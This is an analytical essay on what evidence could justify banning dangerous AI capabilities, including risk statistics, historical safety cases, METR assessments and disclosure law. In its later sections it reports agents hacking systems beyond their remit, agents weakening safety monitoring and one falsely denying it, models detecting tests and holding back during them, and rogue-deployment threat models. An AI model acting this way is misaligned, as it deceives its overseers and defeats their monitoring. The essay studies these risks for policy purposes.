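The most obvious evidence of safety is that nothing has gone wrong so far, and the calculation for failure-free tests also applies to years without a disaster. If a disaster has the same probability p every year, independently of other years, then after n years without one we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article aimed at surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has performed 30 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 10%.

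Ruling out a yearly risk of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, roughly six times as long as people have been writing. A risk that small still matters if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, because the expected loss is 800,000 lives a year. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and by the exact formula, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, four years without a catastrophe can't exclude a yearly risk as high as 53%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk has been that high, but that judgment rests on what people know about chatbots, not on the length of the record.

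The 53% is the highest value consistent with the record, not a best guess. An official who used it as the probability of harm when deciding what to ban would ban almost everything. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such caution can backfire when the figure is used to make a decision. They recommend combining the record with all other available information. Without it, the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. For example, after ten quiet years, two standard ways of representing ignorance about p give average estimates of about 8% and 5%.

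The rule of three also assumes that p stays the same, but developers keep releasing more capable systems. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend drawn from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

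### Whether survival is evidence of safety

Some writers think even a very long record of survival would mislead. Anyone who examines the Earth's past will find that no disaster has killed everyone, however common such disasters are on planets like ours, because one that did would have left nobody to examine it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes occur. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, say that the Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security".

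Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem by using the ages of planets. If the universe were very dangerous, most surviving observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this follows only if a catastrophe is as effective at preventing a habitable planet from forming as at destroying one later. Most of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom discuss don't meet that condition.

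The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no problem to solve, because survival is ordinary evidence of safety. Suppose fatal disasters either never happen or have a 50% chance of happening each century. In the dangerous case, a planet has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten centuries. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should therefore favour the safe one by about 1,000 to one after ten quiet centuries. Ten tails in a row would favour a two-tailed coin over a fair one by the same amount.

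The usual reply is that survivors would see a past without catastrophe whether the world was dangerous or safe. Thomas accepts this but points out that a dangerous world is much less likely to have survivors. His argument seems right, but it gives little reassurance about AI because a four-year record is weak evidence even without any survivorship problem.

Survivorship limits what regulators can learn from counting incidents, because even a database of thousands of small injuries can never include a disaster that ends record-keeping. Likewise, until a catastrophe happens, a government that always waits for proof of harm can truthfully say that its policy has never led to one.

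### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

Calculation can sometimes replace experience as evidence about a catastrophe. In 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, warned that the bomb's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Each reaction would release energy that could set off more, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer travelled from California to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theory division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and thought a runaway reaction extremely unlikely.

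*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the argument in a secret 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues. Fusion would heat the air, but hot electrons would give off X-rays that carried energy away. The fire could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists used an estimate that exaggerated the danger. The air still lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered, although the margin was smaller at very high temperatures.

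The first nuclear test went ahead in July 1945 without measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made those measurements with a specially built accelerator and found that the nuclei fused even less readily than the report had assumed.

A 1959 magazine article claimed that Compton had been willing to proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe rejected the idea of a threshold, saying that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Teller and his co-authors were more cautious and ended their report by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was weak.

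This was still strong evidence of safety because the disaster required one physical condition, established theory described that condition, and the physicists could choose pessimistic values wherever they were unsure. Automated AI research has no equivalent calculation because no theory predicts how a system's goals will change when it designs its successor, so researchers don't know which quantities to compare.

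### The Large Hadron Collider reviews

The Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together, raised similar fears before it started up in 2008. Some critics thought it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets.

The reviewers had natural experiments to examine. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with much more energy than the LHC's protons. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

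A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. The reviewers therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars would have shorter lives than astronomers observe. This evidence also avoids the survivorship problem, since people on Earth could notice that distant stars were missing.

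Ellis and his colleagues did not rest their conclusion on one argument. They also argued that theory predicts tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once, and that any stable ones would probably carry an electric charge, which would make them stop inside the Earth or the Sun. More than a decade of LHC collisions without a disaster adds very little evidence compared with billions of years of cosmic rays. There is no comparable evidence from nature about automated AI research.

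### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10^−40. Even if the calculation was excellent, the chance that it contained a mistake was surely much higher than that.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. A regulator needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe overall, which is

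P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The overall risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

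A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American weapons designers predicted an explosion equivalent to 4–8 million tonnes of TNT. It reached 15 million because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

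The safety case for an earlier American collider used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion a year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored survivorship. If Thomas is right about survivorship, this was not a serious flaw. But experts still disagree about it, which shows how hard it is to certify such an argument.

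When a stated risk is already close to zero, allowing for mistakes in the calculation should raise it, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. For the same reason, someone who calculates a very high risk, such as a 99.9% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone, should lower the figure.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and his co-authors reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Their reply depends on telling plausible mechanisms from invented ones, much as the Pfizer judgment separated scientific risks from hypothetical ones.

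The formula's main weakness is that P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails, is often a guess. An activity can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. If the probability of disaster given a failed argument were one in a million, the overall risk in the example would be about two in a billion. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying falsely precise estimates than for producing reliable ones.

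A developer who must prove safety gains little by calculating a risk to more decimal places. A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions helps much more because it can still hold if the first fails, just as an airliner's second independent control can still work if the first fails. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. Both teams would need access to the developer's systems and records, which is another reason to impose a burden of production.

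### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently argued against developing the ability to make mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made and natural evolution could not produce. Many of the molecules of life have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite form.

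In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in the journal Science in December 2024, 38 scientists (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) warned that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants while escaping many of their immune defences. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. The viruses that normally kill bacteria would not recognise mirror ones, and doctors could not distribute mirror antibiotics to whole ecosystems. Most of the group had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

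Experiments support some steps in the case that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. Mirror proteins resist being cut up by immune cells, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. Many ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so their mirror versions should be able to as well. The effect on a whole ecosystem is the least certain part, and no safe experiment could test it directly.

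Adamala and colleagues conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They say research with that aim should not be permitted or funded. They would also block certain components, such as a complete mirror genome, but would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs. Researchers could also use these molecules to study the immune response without building a mirror bacterium.

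The warning has started a policy debate. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on it in June 2025, and that year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The scientists thought the capability was at least a decade away, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years.

Experts will sometimes support a ban based on reasoning and partial evidence, as they did with mirror bacteria. But society would lose little by banning mirror bacteria, because chemists can make most of the useful molecules in other ways and no large industry depends on the organism. Automated AI research already exists and may be extremely valuable, so the case for banning it has to be stronger.

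### The case against relying on such probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor regard probabilities of AI catastrophe as personal judgements and would not accept a ban on AI development based on those probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they contrast AI with enormous asteroid impacts, whose probability astronomers can estimate because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency.

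Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

A good track record would not show which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that he never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that he was worse than a forecaster without this flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it.

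Some critics of restrictions on AI development want anyone who proposes them to justify the estimate of existential risk behind them. These critics think governments should reject such restrictions and choose policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They don't apply the same scrutiny to low estimates, because those aren't being used to limit anyone's freedom.

This is a strong objection to a ban that rests only on a survey of experts, but it is less persuasive as a reason never to restrict AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk, but nobody has a record or a tested theory from which to estimate that either. Placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is also a political choice about freedom, and a government could reasonably choose otherwise when a mistake would be irreversible.

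*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that officials have to use rough expert judgement when they can't avoid a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper also argues that the worry about acting on absurdly small probabilities doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny.

The tournament's forecasters might have agreed on a policy. In the earlier example, a one-year ban with testing was the best option for estimates between about 0.2% and 7.5%, and both medians fall in that range. This is only an illustration, because the losses were invented and the forecasts are four years old and cover AI in general.

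The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria and the LHC reviewers both gave reasons that other experts could check. The scientists gave no probability of disaster, and the reviewers did not base their conclusion on one. A regulator who wants to put automated AI research on the prohibited list should likewise explain each step on the path to disaster and what evidence would show that the step is unlikely. Critics could then challenge the argument without having to guess how the regulator arrived at a probability.

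### Whether smaller incidents would come first

People who would rather wait also argue that large disasters usually follow precursor events, which are smaller incidents or near misses that share part of the causal path. They conclude that a regulator could wait for these events without waiting for the catastrophe.

Engineers can learn far more from precursors to a catastrophe than from a clean record. Suppose a valve in a nuclear plant fails about once a year, and engineers have good reason to think that one failure in 1,000 would lead to a meltdown. They would then estimate that this cause produces one meltdown every 1,000 years. They could make this estimate after a few years of failures, but would need about 3,000 years without a meltdown to establish a similar limit. American nuclear regulators have used this kind of analysis since 1979.

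That year's accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows that a precursor helps only if someone recognises it and acts in time. The precursor came in 1977, when a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and survived. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time the same combination of faults occurred at Three Mile Island and melted about half of the core.

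Smaller incidents are useful evidence about a catastrophe only if they are the kind that could lead to it. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe, but the rate of slips and falls was a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. A drop in offensive chatbot replies would be almost no evidence of whether automated AI research could escape human control.

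Many AI harms will give plenty of warning. Fraud, sexual deepfakes and biased hiring tools harm people one at a time, so regulators can act after the early cases if they can detect them. Cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals will probably give some warning too, since attackers tend to succeed against weaker targets first. The exception is a flaw in widely used software that lets an attacker hit thousands of targets at once.

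Biological weapons are more worrying. Police may discover a failed plot, and laboratory tests may show that a model gives dangerous help. But a contagious germ spreads by itself, so the first successful release could be the catastrophe. The same is true of mirror bacteria.

Loss of control over automated AI research is the hardest case. There is a good argument that warnings would come first, because developers build systems in generations and a weaker system would probably make clumsy attempts to evade control before a stronger one succeeded. Companies have already reported agents escaping their restrictions. But a system that could tell it was being watched might behave well until it was able to escape control. Training a model to stop misbehaving in tests could also hide the problem, because it may teach the model to avoid detection instead of removing the cause.

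The time between a warning and a disaster also matters. Nuclear regulators can study an incident for months while the plant's design stays the same. If automated research greatly sped up AI development, an AI system that caused an incident might be several generations old before legislators finished debating what happened. A law that relied on such warnings would therefore need to specify in advance which events would trigger a provisional listing.

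## What tests and incidents can prove about an AI capability

Legislators need to know what an event would prove before they can make it a trigger for provisional listing. Until a large harm occurs, a regulator may have test results, trials with human users and incident reports. These can support four claims: that a system can do something, that it tends to do it, that it gives people an ability they lacked, and that injury results.

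How much an AI system's own tendencies matter depends on the feared harm. If someone might use the system to build a weapon, that person supplies the motive, and the regulator mainly needs to know how much the system helps. If the system might escape control by itself, its tendencies matter much more. *Progress Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, covers both ability and tendencies for the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs without people knowing. A finding of ability alone would be much less worrying, because a system that is able to do this may have no tendency to do it.

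### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

A system that completes a task in a fair test can do that task. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have worded the request badly, allowed too little time or left out tools that a determined user would have. The model may also have held back during the test.

Suppose a regulator thinks a model is as likely as not to have a dangerous ability, and a test for it never gives a false alarm but detects the ability only 60% of the time. If the model passes, it has the ability. If it fails, the probability that it has the ability drops only from 50% to about 29%. Testers can make a failure more informative by trying harder to get the model to succeed, and they should report how hard they tried.

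A successful test shows only that the system can do the test task, which may leave out the hardest part of the real one. Tests of how a system tends to behave are even less reliable, because behaviour depends on the situation. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 tests for misbehaviour and 36 tests of ability. The study found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds of test, often from signs that the setting is fake.

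### A trial with 153 novices

AI models outperform experts on some written biology tests, so many people fear that the models could help a novice make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models also help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for an eight-week study in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

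The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks, which model the essential steps in making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it), but this difference fell just short of significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,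 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This result can't show that later models are safe. It is weak evidence even about the models in the trial, because so few people succeeded in either group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from about 7% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the change. Completion rates were also higher with AI at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. One obstacle was that the models often recommended the wrong DNA fragments, a mistake that better models may not make. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

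The trial doesn't support a ban on the tested models either. The best estimate is a modest benefit, and the range includes zero. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the steps separately, so even those who finished had not shown that they could make a virus from scratch. Growing cells is also an ordinary skill that biology students need.

One of the models was Claude Opus 4. The trial would have given a regulator very little reason to prohibit the model, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to release it with extra safeguards against weapons misuse.

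Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. If a law required a trial like this before every listing, the evidence would always come from old models.

### Marginal risk

Hong and colleagues measured marginal risk by comparing AI users with internet users. Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what people could already do without it, and it is usually the right thing to measure. If a library book gives the same dangerous advice as a chatbot, banning the chatbot will prevent little harm. AI can also add risk by making something easier. People could fake nudes with photo-editing software long before nudifiers existed, but far fewer did because it took skill and time.

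The measured effect of an AI capability depends heavily on the baseline. A developer may prefer to compare its new model with the models already on sale. If each model raises a novice's chance of success by 20% over the previous one, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is about six times as high. A regulator deciding whether to list a capability should therefore use as its baseline a world in which no AI system has it. Existing models still matter to the decision, because a ban will prevent less harm if it can't be enforced against them.

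### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR had an unusually close look inside Anthropic when it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and test scores.

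Their main public measure, a composite of many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

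A doubling in the pace of AI progress may imply a much larger speedup in researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that models improve through both better methods and more computing power. If each had contributed half of past progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, progress from better methods would have to triple for the total to double. Because experiments also need computing power, researchers' own work would have to speed up even more. Cotra puts the necessary speedup at very roughly tenfold, but this figure depends on a simple economic model and is much less certain than the doubling. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

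The assessment would only partly prove the first precursor trait in the American superintelligence bill, which covers systems that automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. That is evidence against full automation, though the bill might also cover a system that automates many smaller tasks. The evidence for great acceleration is stronger. If a doubling counts as "great", METR's work might show that this is more likely than not, which is the civil standard. It would not meet the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because some of the analyses showed hardly any acceleration.

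A prosecutor would also have difficulty because METR measured a company's progress, while the bill prohibits systems. Anthropic's safety policy has a similar threshold, which the company meets if AI doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not. Both statements can be true, but a court would need to know which system had the trait.

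Other ways of measuring the speedup also have problems. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a smaller factor of 1.4 to 2. Self-reports of speed may also be inaccurate. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) found that some developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI, which probably hides some of the largest gains.

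Even solid proof that a model accelerates R&D would not prove that it is dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models from July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### The OpenAI incidents

Incidents show what AI systems do outside a test. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. According to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026), the best known was an agent that acted on its own to hack a system at Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed four more cases in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini,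 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to the Australian publication Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

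On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases are good evidence that agents can break into real systems and that they sometimes go beyond what people want. They don't show how often this happens, because that depends on how many tasks the agents did without trouble. Nineteen cases would be alarming in 10,000 tasks but much less so in ten billion. The list also includes only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. A count based on news reports, like the European Commission's, could not have included the Medicare breach until someone disclosed it.

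The Medicare breach is, in a limited sense, a precursor event for loss of control. An agent got into a computer system where it did not belong, and the people affected did not know for months. Nothing in the public account suggests that the agent copied itself, resisted shutdown or pursued a long-term plan. The two monitoring cases look like closer precursors, since an AI system would probably have to weaken human oversight before escaping control.

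Nobody can yet estimate how often an agent that disables a monitor would go on to escape control, the way nuclear engineers can estimate how often a faulty valve would lead to a meltdown. A regulator could reasonably use such an incident to trigger an investigation or a short provisional listing, but not to calculate the probability of catastrophe. The incidents are much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that an agent has the bill's trait of circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. The Medicare breach fits that trait well, and a prosecutor would probably find the trait easier to prove than the automation of research.

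### Who holds the evidence

Nearly all the evidence about AI research and the incidents came from the companies or depended on their permission. OpenAI wrote its own incident reports. Anthropic invited METR's assessment and had the right to remove anything confidential from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

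Companies can also summarise their evidence favourably. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

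Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed partly because of its own tests, which shows why a regulator needs evidence from more than one source.

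### What disclosure laws require

Legislators have begun to make developers produce some of this evidence. The main laws apply to the largest developers or the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Law | Evidence about models | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its catastrophic risks | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
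| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | A public safety framework | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | A detailed report to the European Commission's AI Office before a model goes on sale | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code. The EU's regulator, the AI Office, can also demand documents and test a model itself.

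These laws might still miss useful warnings. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. An agent's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it might have covered a similar leak of European patients' data. SB 53's definition is too narrow for a regulator looking for precursor events, because it leaves out many of the least harmful incidents the regulator could learn from.

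### Shifting only the burden of production

A law could make developers produce the evidence about a capability while leaving the regulator to prove the case for a ban. American employment law divides the responsibilities similarly. In many discrimination cases, a worker first presents enough evidence to raise a suspicion of discrimination. The employer must then produce a legitimate reason for its decision, but the worker still has to convince the court that discrimination occurred.

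This arrangement suits AI because developers hold most of the evidence. It also avoids the main problem with a fully reversed burden, since a developer does not automatically lose if it can't prove that a rare danger is absent. People who disagree about how much evidence a ban needs can still agree that the regulator should see the available evidence.

The duty needs a real penalty. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. A stronger rule would let the regulator assume the worst on any point where a developer withholds evidence, or provisionally list the capability until the developer provides it. As with a fully reversed burden, the regulator should first have to name a specific danger.

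Critics can object that evidence from companies will be partial even if nobody lies, because a company chooses which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and how to describe the results. A company that must hand over every result may also avoid tests that could produce bad news. This objection is serious if the law asks only for existing documents, but weaker if it specifies the tests, gives outside evaluators a right of access and lets the regulator check important results by repeating the tests.

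Industry money doesn't necessarily make evidence worthless either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the novice trial and advised on its design. But Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. A regulator could require developers to take the same precautions.

Anthropic said it redacted its report to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That serves its commercial interests, but anyone worried about runaway AI research has reason to share the concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, therefore suggests that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report. Confidential access would let officials judge evidence too sensitive to publish, but the public would have to trust their judgement. This weakens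 the case for a ban among people who want evidence that outsiders can check.

Full access to the evidence would not end the disagreement. METR saw the redacted evidence and reported that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to combine it.

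## How quickly a prohibited list can be changed, and by whom

Officials may lack the power to ban an AI capability even when they agree it is dangerous. In the EU and in the main American bills, legislators have kept that decision for themselves, so even an urgent ban has to wait for a vote. Drug law often gives this power to officials. In the United States and Britain, an official can ban a new substance within weeks, subject to later checks.

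### The two European routes

Under the EU AI Act, the list of banned practices is slower to change than the list of high-risk systems. The European Commission accepts that the prohibited list, Article 5, can change only through new legislation passed by both Parliament and the Council. The original bans took almost four years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to when they began to apply in February 2025. The later ban on sexual images took about eleven months from the Grok scandal, or just over a year from the proposal that legislators added it to.

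Eleven months was quick by European standards. *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act* (Cabral, 2025) points out that a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act took more than a year and a half from proposal to approval. About four of the eleven months came after the law on sexual images had entered into force, because legislators gave companies time to comply. They could shorten that period for a more dangerous capability without changing the legislative procedure.

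The Commission can change the high-risk list by delegated act, a rule that it makes under power given by a law and that Parliament or the Council can veto. Under Article 7, it may add a use of AI if the use falls within one of eight areas, such as employment or policing, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission reads this as requiring a "demonstrable and comparable risk", and not just new technology or public concern. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection.

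Under Article 97, a delegated act takes effect if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Blocking an act is hard because it takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 97* page lists every provision the Commission can change this way, and Article 5 is not among them.

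Article 112 requires the Commission to assess both lists once a year, but it doesn't require anyone to act on the result. The first report appeared in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Under the text reproduced in *Article 112 Evaluation and Review*, the yearly review of the prohibited list continues only as long as the Commission's delegated powers do, even though those powers have nothing to do with the bans. If Parliament or the Council let the powers expire in 2029, the duty to conduct that review would end too.

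### Cabral's case for a test

Cabral criticises the faster route as too narrow. If a risky use of AI appears outside the eight areas, the Commission can't add it, however serious the harm. It must ask for new legislation, and that could reopen the whole Act to debate. The Commission doesn't have to report on whether the areas need changing until August 2028, and then only every four years.

Cabral would replace the list with a test. Providers would assess the risks of their own systems and accept the high-risk duties if the risks were high enough, while the uses now on the list would be presumed high-risk. He thinks companies would find this more predictable than a list, because a firm with a long development cycle could apply the test today but can't know what legislators will add to a list in three years. He relies on enforcement and the presumption to stop providers from going easy on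 themselves.

His argument concerns high-risk systems, and it is weaker for bans. A provider who misjudges a test for high-risk status must catch up on compliance work and perhaps pay a fine, whereas one who misjudges a test for prohibited status has built a product that nobody may sell. Article 5 already contains something like a test, since its bans on manipulation and exploitation depend on significant harm. This makes the list more flexible than it looks. But those bans did not cover nudifiers, so a broad test can fail to cover even a harm that everybody recognises.

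### Could the Commission have a power to add bans?

In November 2021, more than 100 civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, asked legislators to let the prohibited list grow by the same mechanism as the high-risk list. They objected that the proposal allowed for changes to the high-risk list but treated the banned practices as fixed. Legislators added a yearly review of the prohibited list but did not add the power to expand it through that mechanism.

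The EU's treaties may not allow a broad power of this kind. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators can delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice annulled rules on intercepting boats at the EU's sea borders because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. The judges added that some interferences with fundamental rights are serious enough to require the legislature's involvement. Deciding which uses of AI violate European values looks like the same kind of political choice.

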